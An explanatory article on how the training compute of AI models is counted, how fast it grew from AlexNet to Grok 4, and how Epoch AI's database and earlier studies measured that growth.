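# Growth of the computing power used to train AI models

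## What training compute is and how it is counted

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. For the largest models, it grew by a factor of about four to five every year from around 2010 to May 2024, according to *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year*, a 2024 study by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* page, updated in November 2026, gives a rate of five times a year since 2020 for the largest language models.

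Over ten years, growth of four times a year multiplies compute by about a million, and growth of five times a year multiplies it by almost ten million. AlexNet, an image classifier that researchers at the University of Toronto presented in 2012, took about 4.7 × 10^17 operations to train, according to Epoch AI. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10^26. That is about a billion times as many operations in less than thirteen years, which is equivalent to growth of about 5.1 times a year.

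### What the operations are

A language model is a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. These start out more or less random, and so does the model's output. In pretraining, the first phase of training, a program feeds the model batches of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point in the text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program compares this prediction with the token that actually comes next and shifts each parameter slightly to make the right answer a little more likely. It then repeats the process with the next batch. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in a family that Meta released in July 2024, was pretrained on 15.6 trillion tokens in batches of up to 16 million. That makes around a million rounds of adjustment.

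Nearly all of this work is multiplying and adding. One multiplication or one addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP ("floating point" is the format computers use to store numbers with a fractional part). FLOP measure an amount of work, while floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s, measure the speed of a chip or cluster. The two are easy to mix up because many authors write "FLOPs" for the first and "FLOPS" for the second.

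Some papers measure training compute in petaflop/s-days, a unit of work despite the "/s" in its name. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s does in a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, gives its figures in both FLOP and petaflop/s-days. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or roughly 3,600 petaflop/s-days.

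There are a few conventions to know before comparing numbers. Chips usually perform a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single instruction, and some software counts the pair as one operation, which halves the total. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the part of the database's documentation that covers this, counts the pair as two, in line with the way manufacturers state chip speeds. It also counts an operation on 16-bit numbers the same as one on 32-bit numbers, although the 16-bit kind is cheaper to run. And the usual figure covers only the run that produced the final model. To choose the size of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's team first trained a series of small models on budgets of between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP each, and none of that work is in the model's published total. (Whether to include post-training, the further training that follows pretraining, is a harder matter and has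 become more important since 2024.)

### Counting from the model's size and data

If the size of a model and the amount of training data are public, anyone can work out the compute with a pocket calculator.

Most of a language model's parameters are weights in layers that turn one list of numbers into another. A layer that turns *n* numbers into *m* numbers has *n* × *m* weights, one for each pairing of an input with an output. To get the outputs, the computer multiplies each weight by its input and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. The forward pass, which computes a prediction from the input, therefore takes about 2N FLOP per token for a model with N parameters.

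The computer then runs the backward pass, which traces the error in the prediction back through the layers. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains why this takes twice as many operations as the forward pass. At each layer, the computer calculates how the error depends on the layer's weights, which it will then adjust. It also calculates how the error depends on the layer's inputs, because the calculation for the preceding layer starts from that result. Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about 4N operations per token. Adjusting the weights also takes some arithmetic, but this happens only once per batch, so it adds very little per token when a batch holds millions of tokens.

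The total is 6N FLOP per token. With D tokens of training data, training compute C is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues derived the rule for the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, still calls it the standard approximation. D is the number of tokens processed, so text used twice in training counts twice.

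For Llama 3.1 405B, the calculation is 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens, which is 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta reports 3.8 × 10^25.

For mixture-of-experts models, N in the rule has to be the number of active parameters, meaning those used for each token. These models contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called "experts", and send each token through only a few of them. The unused blocks add no computation for that token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active for each token. *ÜberWeb* lists 36 trillion training tokens for each of the smaller Qwen3 models it includes. If the same number is used for Qwen3-235B-A22B, the rule gives 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, the same value as in Epoch AI's list. Using all 235 billion parameters would give a result more than ten times too high.

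The approximation's main omission is part of attention, the step in which the model combines information from different places in the text. This part multiplies numbers computed from one token by numbers computed from another without using any weights, so a count of parameters misses it. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, puts the missing part at 6 × S × d × L FLOP per token, where S is the length in tokens of the text that the model handles at once, d is the width of its layers and L is the number of layers. For most of its training, Llama 3.1 405B had S = 8,192, d = 16,384 and L = 126, which makes the missing part about 4% of 6N. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper also leaves attention out because it usually accounts for less than 10% of the compute. But the missing part grows with the length of the text. Meta finished pretraining Llama 3.1 405B on stretches of 131,072 tokens, and at that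 length the missing part is about two thirds of 6N.

Some developers avoid the problem by adding up all the major operations. *Apertus* (2025) does this with a short script and reports 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP for training an open model with 70 billion parameters.

The 6ND rule can overestimate compute for small and old models. The original Transformer of 2017 had 213 million parameters and trained on about 7.5 billion tokens, so the rule gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Epoch AI counted layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10^18. Most of the gap comes from two embedding tables, in which the computer looks up a list of numbers for each token. They hold 62 million parameters, but a lookup takes no arithmetic. Without them the rule gives 6.8 × 10^18. In Llama 3.1 405B such a table holds only about half a percent of the parameters, so it hardly affects the estimate. The difference does matter to researchers who fit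 precise curves to small models. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares three versions of the rule on the same training runs, and the exponent that describes how fast models improve with compute varies from 0.065 to 0.074 depending on the version. Errors of this size matter little for a trend in which compute grows a millionfold.

### Counting from the hardware

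The other way to get at training compute is to ask which machines did the work and for how long. Developers train large models on specialized chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium series. Each type has a peak speed, which the manufacturer gives in its specifications. Multiplying the peak speed by the number of chips and by the number of seconds gives the most work that the cluster could possibly have done. No real training run gets there, so the last factor is utilization, the share of peak speed that the run achieves:

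C = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilization × seconds

Utilization is below 100% mainly because chips often wait for data from their own memory and, in large clusters, for results from other chips. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the typical range for large training runs. Meta reported 38–43% for Llama 3.1 405B.

ImageGPT, an image-generating model from OpenAI, is a good example because OpenAI published little about the hardware beyond saying that the iGPT-L version trained for roughly 2,500 V100-days, the equivalent of 2,500 days on a single Nvidia V100 chip. At 86,400 seconds per day, that is 2.16 × 10^8 chip-seconds. The V100's peak speed is 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At full speed, the chips would have performed 2.7 × 10^22 operations, and at a utilization of 0.3 the result is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

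Two of those inputs are guesses, because OpenAI stated neither the utilization nor the number format. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers because a large company training a model in 2020 would probably have used them. The format can matter more than the utilization, since the same chip has very different peak speeds for different formats. For MedBERT, a medical model that trained for a week on one V100, the missing details about format could change the estimate by a factor of four. Assuming a utilization of 0.3 when the true value was 0.5, both within the usual range, would change it by a factor of only 1.7. At the growth rates of the past decade, the training compute of the largest models increases by that factor in about four months.

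This is why Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the parameters and the data, and turns to the hardware when it doesn't. The hardware rule is also handy for models with unusual or complicated designs, where counting operations layer by layer would be laborious. (For many recent models the developers publish neither set of facts, and outsiders have to work from indirect evidence.)

Llama 3.1 405B allows a check of one rule against the other. Meta reports that 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips each sustained about 400 × 10^12 FLOP/s during the main stage of training, or 6.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s for the whole cluster. At that speed, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP takes 67 days. Meta also describes a 54-day stretch of the same run, with 466 interruptions, so 67 days of computing is about right.

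### Growth rates and doubling times

Charts of training compute nearly always use a logarithmic scale, on which each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, usually ten. An ordinary scale can't show such a wide range of values legibly. If its bar for Grok 4 were a metre tall, the bar for GPT-3 would be about 0.6 millimetres tall and the bar for AlexNet about a nanometre. On a logarithmic scale, AlexNet sits a little below 10^18, GPT-3 between 10^23 and 10^24, and Grok 4 between 10^26 and 10^27. Growth by a constant factor each year appears as a straight line, and faster growth makes the line steeper. However, a logarithmic scale also makes big differences look small, so a model that sits slightly below another may have used half as much compute.

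Some authors give the slope of this line as a growth factor per year, some as a number of powers of ten per year (often under the name "orders of magnitude", or OOM), and some as a doubling time. Converting between them is simple. If compute multiplies by g in a year, it multiplies by g^(T/12) in T months. Setting this equal to 2 and solving for T gives:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

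| Growth per year | Powers of ten per year | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0.30 | 12 months | about 1,000x |
| 4x | 0.60 | 6 months | about 1 million x |
| 5x | 0.70 | 5.2 months | about 10 million x |
| 11.5x | 1.06 | 3.4 months | about 40 billion x |

The last row is included because a doubling time of 3.4 months is a well-known early estimate. At that rate, compute grows almost three times as much in a year as it would with a doubling time of six months. Growth rates of 4x and 5x a year differ by less than a month in doubling time, but over a decade the difference compounds to a factor of nine. "Four to five times a year" is therefore a fairly loose description of long-run growth.

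### Why people track it

One attraction of training compute is that it can be measured. The same unit works for an image classifier from 2012 and a chatbot from 2025, and a few published facts are often enough to calculate a model's training compute. There is no comparable unit for the quality of training data or of a model's design.

Models trained with more compute also tend to be more capable. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss, meaning how badly they predict text they have not seen. The loss fell smoothly and predictably as compute rose. With a well-chosen model size, it was proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, so ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11%. Some of the trends in the study held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

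Developers plan around this regularity. Before training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's team forecast its score on ARC Challenge, a test of multiple-choice science questions. They first measured how the probability of the correct answers rose with compute in small models trained with at most 10^22 FLOP. Then they used those models and the older Llama 2 family to translate probabilities into test scores. The forecast for the 405B model, which used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of the small models, was only slightly too low.

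That worked within one family of models with similar data and methods. The link is weaker across developers, because one team may get better results than another from the same compute. Epoch AI still calls compute the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities, and attributes about two thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade to greater scale.

Regulators also use training compute. A developer can calculate it before training begins, from the planned model size and amount of data, and so can tell in advance whether a rule will apply. Some regulatory frameworks set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which Epoch AI also uses to define large-scale models. GPT-3, the largest model in the world in 2020, used three times that amount. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open models, and the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b, used five times the threshold.

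## Growth up to 2022 and the first attempts to measure it

For most of the history of machine learning, training compute grew about as fast as computers improved. Landmarks of those decades include the perceptron, a pattern-sorting machine of the late 1950s; Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959; Gerald Tesauro's backgammon player of 1992; and the fast face detector that Paul Viola and Michael Jones published in 2001. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) fitted a trend line to 19 systems from 1952 to 2010. The line rises from about 3 × 10^4 to 2 × 10^14 FLOP. A person doing one operation every ten seconds by hand could complete 3 × 10^4 in about two working weeks, while one of the graphics chips that trained AlexNet could complete 2 × 10^14 in about six minutes.

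The trend line for training compute passes through about 5 × 10^5 FLOP in 1959, 2 × 10^11 in 1992 and 6 × 10^12 in 2001, though individual systems could be far above or below it. On this trend, compute doubled every 21 months, close to the rate of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Researchers could therefore roughly keep up with the trend by replacing their computers from time to time.

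### From graphics chips to corporate clusters

Manufacturers designed graphics chips, or GPUs, for video games, which require the same simple arithmetic for many pixels at once. Training a neural network involves similar work. Researchers were training networks on GPUs by 2006, according to Sevilla and colleagues, and by 2009 one team had used them for a network with 100 million parameters. A network that the Université de Montréal published in May 2010 took 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. AlexNet, in September 2012, took over a thousand times as much.

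AlexNet's developers trained it for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the first widely read study of the trend, estimates the total compute in an appendix using the two usual methods. Counting operations gives 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, and calculating from the hardware, with an assumed utilization of 33%, gives 5.0 × 10^17. AlexNet became famous for its accuracy, but it didn't use the most training compute of any model that year, as Epoch AI lists a feature-learning system from July 2012 at 6.0 × 10^17 FLOP.

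To increase training compute further, developers needed more chips per model. OpenAI estimates that most results between 2012 and 2014 used one to eight GPUs, and that large-scale results in the next two years used 10 to 100. The usual method was data parallelism, in which each chip keeps a copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch, and then the chips combine their updates. Using more chips therefore means using bigger batches, but beyond a certain size, a bigger batch adds little to what the model learns in each round. Around 2016, researchers found ways to train with much larger batches. Faster links between chips and Google's TPUs also helped.

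Google's neural translation system GNMT, from September 2016, shows how much training compute had grown and how rough the estimates can be. OpenAI's estimate starts from a research version trained on 96 GPUs for nine days, which at 33% utilization comes to about 2.1 × 10^20 FLOP. The production version learned from 100 to 1,000 times as much data but went through it once instead of ten times, so it needed 10 to 100 times as much compute. OpenAI multiplied by about 32, the middle of this range on a logarithmic scale. The result is 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP, which is the value in Epoch AI's list and 14,000 times AlexNet's compute.

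DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, then used far more compute on the board game Go. According to the estimates in use in 2022, AlphaGo Master took about 22 times as much compute as any system before it, and AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, took about twice as much as AlphaGo Master. AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself, without any human games. Self-play takes a lot of compute because the program runs its network many times to choose each move. AlphaZero, a successor that also learned chess, ran its network about 800 times per move, or about 160,000 times in a game of around 200 moves.

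Self-play is also easy to spread over many chips because the games don't depend on one another. DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation TPUs for AlphaZero's self-play and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the network, according to *The role of trust in human-machine teaming and lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2020), a book chapter on military AI.

These AlphaGo figures are now in doubt. OpenAI put AlphaGo Zero at about 300,000 times AlexNet, or roughly 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's current list puts it at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, over 200 times lower, without giving a reason. The newer figure may leave out the self-play games. Choosing a move takes about 800 forward passes, while training once on the resulting position takes the equivalent of three, so playing would take roughly 270 times as much computation as training. Leaving out the games would therefore produce a gap of about the size observed.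 Whether to count them is a matter of definition, since they generated the data that the network learned from, whereas AlexNet was trained on data that already existed.

The next landmark was OpenAI's GPT-3 in May 2020, which took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train, about 660,000 times as much as AlexNet. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) ranks the computing system it needed as effectively one of the five largest supercomputers in the world. By then the main requirement was money. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough outside estimates of $35 million for training AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3, amounts that few university groups could have paid. Across the field, the cost of training roughly tripled each year between 2009 and 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023).

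### OpenAI's estimate of 3.4 months

*AI and compute* appeared in May 2018, between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3. In it, OpenAI estimated the compute used to train 15 systems that were relatively well known, had used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail. OpenAI aimed to get each estimate right within a factor of two or three, and checked most of them with the systems' developers. The two estimation methods agreed fairly well where both could be used. For VGG, an image classifier from 2014, they gave 0.098 and 0.12 petaflop/s-days.

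OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years would have given a factor of seven. (The first version of the post gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and used an 18-month doubling time for Moore's law, as quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*.) OpenAI thought the growth could continue for several more years. It estimated that the largest runs used hardware worth less than $10 million, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware.

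The analysis covered only large training runs, and OpenAI added a list of important results that had needed little compute. One was the original Transformer, which used nearly 20,000 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero, from the same year.

In November 2019 OpenAI extended the series back to the perceptron by adding ten older papers. Many of these contained few details about the computers used, so OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude. Between 1959 and 2012, training compute doubled about every two years. The field's booms and "AI winters", when funding and interest fell sharply, were barely visible in the data. OpenAI attributed the slow growth to limits on how much compute a project could use and to how much researchers were willing to spend.

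The 3.4-month figure became the standard one, but it depends heavily on the years it covers. The calculation is easy to repeat with only two points, AlexNet and one later model:

| Later model | Date | Compute relative to AlexNet | Doubling time since AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | September 2016 | 14,000x | 3.5 months |
| AlphaGo Zero, by OpenAI's estimate | October 2017 | 300,000x | 3.3 months |
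| AlphaGo Zero, by Epoch AI's current estimate | October 2017 | 1,400x | 5.8 months |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 660,000x | 4.8 months |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | 1.8 million x | 5.2 months |

By OpenAI's figures, the record for training compute rose about twentyfold in the 13 months from GNMT to AlphaGo Zero, then only about doubled in the next 31 months, to GPT-3. An analysis from May 2018 could include the jump but not the slowdown that followed. With only 15 systems over five years, a few very large ones at the end also make the trend line steeper. Growth from AlexNet to GNMT alone gives a similar rate, but GNMT's figure includes the factor of 32. Without that factor, the doubling time between the two would be 5.4 months.

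Later analysis by Sevilla and colleagues supported OpenAI's estimate for the period it covered. Using 31 models from the same years, they estimated a doubling time of 3.7 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months. When they extended the period to February 2022, with 93 models, their estimate rose to 5.7 months.

### Three eras

Sevilla and colleagues gathered 123 "milestone" systems from 1952 to 2022, several times more than anyone before them. To qualify, a system had to involve learning, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to be notable, for instance for having over 1,000 citations, historical importance or use in an important product. Papers from 2020 onwards were too new to have many citations, so the team used its own judgment for those.

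If a paper did not state its training compute, the team counted operations or worked from the hardware, as OpenAI had done. Papers often left out the type of chip, so the team guessed it from the year of publication. It often assumed a utilization of 10%, according to Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary of the paper. OpenAI usually assumed 33%, which would give a figure about three times as high for the same run. If an error like this is about the same in every period, it raises or lowers all the estimates but does not change the growth rate.

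To get the confidence intervals, the team drew a random sample of models from its data, allowing repeats, and fitted a new line. It did this 1,000 times and took the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Each time, it also multiplied every estimate by a random number between one half and two, because different methods had produced estimates for the same model that differed by about that much. The intervals therefore cover chance in the choice of models and ordinary estimation errors, but not systematic bias in which papers the team found.

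The team removed a handful of systems with unusually low compute, mostly from new areas such as poker and hide-and-seek. It then divided the rest into three groups:

| Group | Models | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 | 1.5x |
| Regular-scale models, 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 | 4.3x |
| Large-scale models, September 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 | 2.3x |

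Sevilla and colleagues call these the Pre Deep Learning Era, the Deep Learning Era and the Large-Scale Era. (Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers.) The change around 2010 is the best supported of the divisions, because the intervals for the doubling time before and after it are far apart and OpenAI had found a similar break with different data. The exact year chosen has little effect on the estimate. For all models together, the doubling time is 5.6 months if the fit starts in 2010 and 5.7 months if it starts in 2012, the year of AlexNet.

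The Large-Scale Era runs alongside the Deep Learning Era rather than following it. "Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" argues that around the time of the first AlphaGo, in late 2015, a few companies began to train flagship models with 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as the ordinary trend would suggest. The compute used to train these flagships then grew more slowly than the compute used for other models.

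### Doubts about the large-scale era

Sevilla and colleagues first picked the large-scale models by eye and then looked for a rule that would reproduce their choice. Under this rule, a model counts as large-scale if the logarithm of its compute is at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models from about the same time.

When the authors presented the work online, a commenter objected that they seemed to have taken a handful of the most expensive models from each year and labelled them differently. The commenter asked why Turing-NLG, GPT-J, GShard and Switch, all big language models, did not belong to the large-scale era, and suspected that a slightly different selection of papers could lead to wildly different conclusions. Another reader agreed that these four fitted better among the large-scale models.

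The borderline cases are hard to classify as regular or large-scale. Epoch AI now lists Microsoft's Turing-NLG, from February 2020, at 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is about ten times the value on the paper's regular trend line for that month and about a tenth of the value on its large-scale line. Google's Switch, from January 2021, took 8.2 × 10^22 FLOP and was much closer to the large-scale line.

One of the authors replied that the selection was half intuition and half convenience, and that a reasonable person could put these models and several others, such as DALL-E and OpenAI Five, on either side. He conceded that the team should have been more open about the effect of the threshold, but he defended the distinction itself. He argued that companies had abruptly raised their budgets for a few flagship models around 2016, and that anyone who mixed those with the rest would mistake two steady,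 parallel trends for very fast growth until 2017 followed by a slowdown.

The paper has some evidence for this. The training compute of regular models doubled every 5.9 months from 2016 to 2022, close to the 5.3 months for all models from 2010 to 2016, so the trend is continuous when the large-scale models are removed. The paper also reports results with lower thresholds for counting a model as large-scale. At 0.54 standard deviations, the large-scale group grows from 20 models to 32, and its doubling time changes only from 10.3 to 11.6 months.

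This addresses the concern about particular models, but it doesn't show that there were two groups. Any scatter of points has an upper edge, and fitting a line to the points near that edge will produce a second trend above the first. A single trend also fits the later years reasonably well. For all models from 2016 to 2022, the doubling time is 6.7 months, with an interval of 4.9 to 10.0 months that easily includes the earlier rate.

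The two growth rates also could not both have lasted. Training compute doubled every 5.7 months for regular models and every 9.9 months for large-scale ones, so the regular models were catching up. The large-scale trend line was roughly 1,500 times above the regular one at the start of the Large-Scale Era and about 40 times above it by early 2022. At those rates, the regular models would have overtaken the large-scale models around 2028, which makes no sense if "large-scale" means unusually large for the time.

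The slower growth of the flagships also owes something to AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which sit high up near the beginning of the period. The authors looked separately at record-setting models, meaning those that used more compute than any before them. From 2016 to 2022 these doubled every 8.5 months with the two AlphaGo systems and every 7.5 months without them. The fit also became much tighter, with the share of the variation that the line explains rising from 66% to 93%. (The same two systems distort later estimates of frontier growth, and Epoch AI left them out of its 2024 study.)

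Newer data also make the start of the era less clear. Epoch AI's current list includes a language model from December 2014, SNM-skip, that used 3.0 × 10^20 FLOP. The first AlphaGo, ten months later, used only slightly more, 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP. If both figures are right, the jump in late 2015 was less sudden than it looked in 2022.

The paper that proposed the Large-Scale Era is itself "not confident in the distinction between large-scale and regular-scale models". It also offers several possible reasons why compute grew more slowly for the largest models, including the chip shortage of 2020–22, the difficulty of running very large clusters, limited budgets and undisclosed large models. The division is a useful reminder that compute can grow at different rates for the most expensive models and ordinary ones, but dating the era relies on a small number of models and a good deal of judgment.

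### Predictions of a slowdown

By July 2018, soon after OpenAI published its growth rate, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, was considering what would follow if experiments kept growing that fast, and argued that they could not do so for many years. By 2021, nobody had announced a model near the scale that OpenAI's trend implied. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, calculated that such a model would need about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3 and cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion.

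Lohn and Musser worked out the costs in detail in January 2022 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. They started with the rental price of Google's TPUs, about $450 per petaflop/s-day if the chips ran at full speed. At that price, GPT-3 would have cost $1.65 million to train. They thought the true figure was probably closer to $4.6 million, but used low prices throughout to avoid exaggerating the problem. If the trend had held, a model trained by the end of 2021 would have used just over a million petaflop/s-days and cost over $450 million.

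From there, the cost of a training run would grow 11.5-fold every year. By May 2023 a run would have cost about $13 billion, as much as the search for the Higgs boson. By October 2024 the cost would have exceeded the Apollo program's yearly budget, scaled to today's economy, and by June 2026 the GDP of the United States.

Even if the price of computing halved every two years, training costs would still rise about eightfold a year, which would delay the GDP date by less than a year, to May 2027. A calculation based on the supply of chips gave a similar date. Lohn and Musser estimated that about 35 million AI chips went into data centers each year. By the end of 2025, a model on the trend line would have needed every chip in every data center for three years. They admitted that the estimate was loose, but with growth this fast, even a tenfold error moves the date by only a year.

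The largest models also no longer fitted on one chip, so developers had to split them up. A single copy of Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model from Microsoft and Nvidia, took up 280 GPUs, which constantly had to pass intermediate results to one another. Lohn and Musser considered this traffic arguably the main obstacle to larger models.

They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years at the latest and might have broken already, since GPT-3 had used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days when it predicted 20,000. The cost argument is hard to fault, and Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* accepts that growth far above Moore's law cannot last for many years. But the argument only rules out growth of 11.5 times a year. Spending can keep pace with growth of four times a year for much longer, so the argument is little help in predicting how far growth will fall.

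In *Scaling AI*, published in December, Lohn (2023) returned to the subject with newer data from Epoch AI. He kept only models that had used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder, and compared a straight trend line with one that bends once. The bent line, with slower growth after the bend, fit the data much better. On a standard test that penalizes the extra flexibility, the odds against the straight line were about fifty million to one. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* describes steep growth through most of the 2010s and slower growth at the start of the 2020s.

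Lohn's preferred explanation was diminishing returns. Using OpenAI's published results for smaller versions of GPT-4, and assuming that GPT-4 had cost $100 million, he estimated that a $10 million model would solve 64% of a set of programming problems, a $100 million model 74%, and a $1 trillion model only about 91%. The time between OpenAI's models had also grown, from about 250 days between the first two GPTs to about 1,000 days between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

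The statistical result is weaker than the odds suggest. The odds show that a bent line fits these points better than a straight one, but the points probably include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, since both were records on the figures then in use. Including these two very high points from 2017 would make earlier growth look faster and later growth look slower.

The critics of the 3.4-month trend turned out to be right. Training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 80 times less than the value on Lohn and Musser's trend line for that date. Grok 4, released in July 2025, was about a thousand times below the line. Lohn and Musser's own guess about GPT-4 was closer. They imagined a model with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and estimated that training it would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days, while GPT-4 actually took about 240,000.

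Growth also outpaced the large-scale models' earlier trend of doubling every 10 months. If that trend had continued from early 2022, the largest models would have reached about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP by July 2025, but training Grok 4 took over thirty times that. Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, compute doubled every 5.8 months on average. Our World in Data's *data-diff* (2026), a log of updates to its datasets, includes a fit to all the models in Epoch AI's data from 2010 to August 2026. The fit gives growth of 4.3 times a year, or a doubling every 5.7 months, which matches Sevilla and colleagues' 2022 figure for regular-scale models.

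## The databases that track AI models and what they include

Most published figures on the growth of training compute now come from a single database, which Epoch AI maintains. Any growth rate calculated from it depends partly on which models the staff looked for, found and chose to count.

The database began in 2021 as a list of models and their parameter counts. Sevilla and colleagues added training compute for their 2022 study of 123 models. By October 2023, the database held over 700 notable models, and Epoch AI had added 240 language models and 170 compute estimates in the preceding six months. The documentation covered only notable models until July 2025, when Epoch AI extended it to every model on record, according to its *Changelog*. The additional models include many that staff had come across in other research, such as research on biology. The total had passed 3,000 by September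 2025 and was 3,545 on 13 June 2026. Epoch AI's *Records* listed 3,731 models in late November 2026.

### Users and other trackers

The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical review from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI), takes its figures on notable models from a 12 February 2026 snapshot of Epoch AI's database. The report counts 95 notable models for 2025, 50 of them from the United States and 30 from China. Stanford HAI warns that the dataset is "not a census of all AI models" and that the totals for past years change as Epoch AI adds entries. The charts in Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* use a copy from 26 November 2026. The Economist, Time, Anthropic and the Brookings Institution have also used the data. Epoch AI's forecast *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is based on the same data, and an official at the UK's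 Department for Science, Innovation and Technology supported and advised that project.

All of these users rely on the same entries, so if two of them report the same growth rate, the second adds no evidence to the first.

Other trackers exist, but Epoch AI has incorporated much of their content. In 2022 there were at least three: the Akronomicon, a leaderboard of large models from the company LightOn; Computer Progress, which collected the compute and test results of models on common benchmarks; and AI Tracker, which recorded what recent models could do. Sevilla and colleagues worked with all three and, with permission, copied part of the trackers' work into the 2022 dataset. Computer Progress, based at MIT, has since presented Sevilla and colleagues' dataset on its own site.

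Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, last edited in February 2024, credits several more lists, including Stanford's "ecosystem graph" of foundation models, Alan Thompson's table of models, Stella Biderman's directory of language models and a Chinese leaderboard called OpenCompass. These lists are useful for finding models that Epoch AI has missed, but they offer little independent evidence about compute.

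OpenAI's 2018 list is the best outside check, although it is short and uses the same estimation methods. The two sources' estimates can still differ widely, as they do for AlphaGo Zero.

### The rules for inclusion

Epoch AI's *Inclusion* sets three conditions for entering the database. There must be reliable documentation that the model exists and is relevant to machine learning, the model must learn in some way, and somebody must actually have trained it. A model that passes can then earn the label "notable" by meeting any one of six criteria. These have changed a good deal since 2022:

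| Criterion | 2022 dataset | February 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | over 5,000 |
| State-of-the-art results | a condition for every model | enough alone | enough alone |
| Use | in a notable context | "significant use" | over a million monthly users |
| Historical significance | enough for notability | enough alone | enough alone |
| Training cost | no rule | no rule | over $1 million, or 1% of the costliest model's cost if that is higher |
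| Staff discretion | for models from 2020 on | no rule | for models as notable as the others |

Epoch AI added the cost rule between May 2024, when its listed criteria did not include it, and May 2025. The rule uses 2023 dollars. Once the most expensive model costs more than $100 million, the threshold is 1% of that model's cost. By September 2025 the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, so the threshold has risen to several million dollars. It will keep rising with the cost of the largest training runs.

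Epoch AI later raised the citation threshold from 1,000 to 5,000, sometime between May 2025 and June 2026. The changelog doesn't record the change, and the database's main page still gave the old number in November 2026. Comparing counts of notable models from different years therefore requires checking which threshold was in force.

To count as state of the art, a model must have been the best at the time at "a task of genuine interest". The usual evidence is a top score on a recognized benchmark, which must have at least 100 citations, at least ten submissions from three or more research groups, or a publication in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Epoch AI can accept other evidence. For example, it counts the weather model GraphCast because of a comparison with other models on a weather database that is not itself a benchmark. When a developer releases several sizes of one model, Epoch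 AI favours the version that used the most compute.

DeepMind's *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015) describes a program that learned to play Atari video games. The paper documents a learning system and reports how well it played, so the program clearly meets all three conditions for entry. The paper's more than 5,000 citations are enough to make the program notable, and the program also advanced the state of the art in game playing.

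*Scaling scaling laws with board games* (2021) also documents trained models, but they meet none of the notability criteria. The paper is not highly cited, and the models took little compute to train and were meant to show how performance changes with scale rather than to achieve record results.

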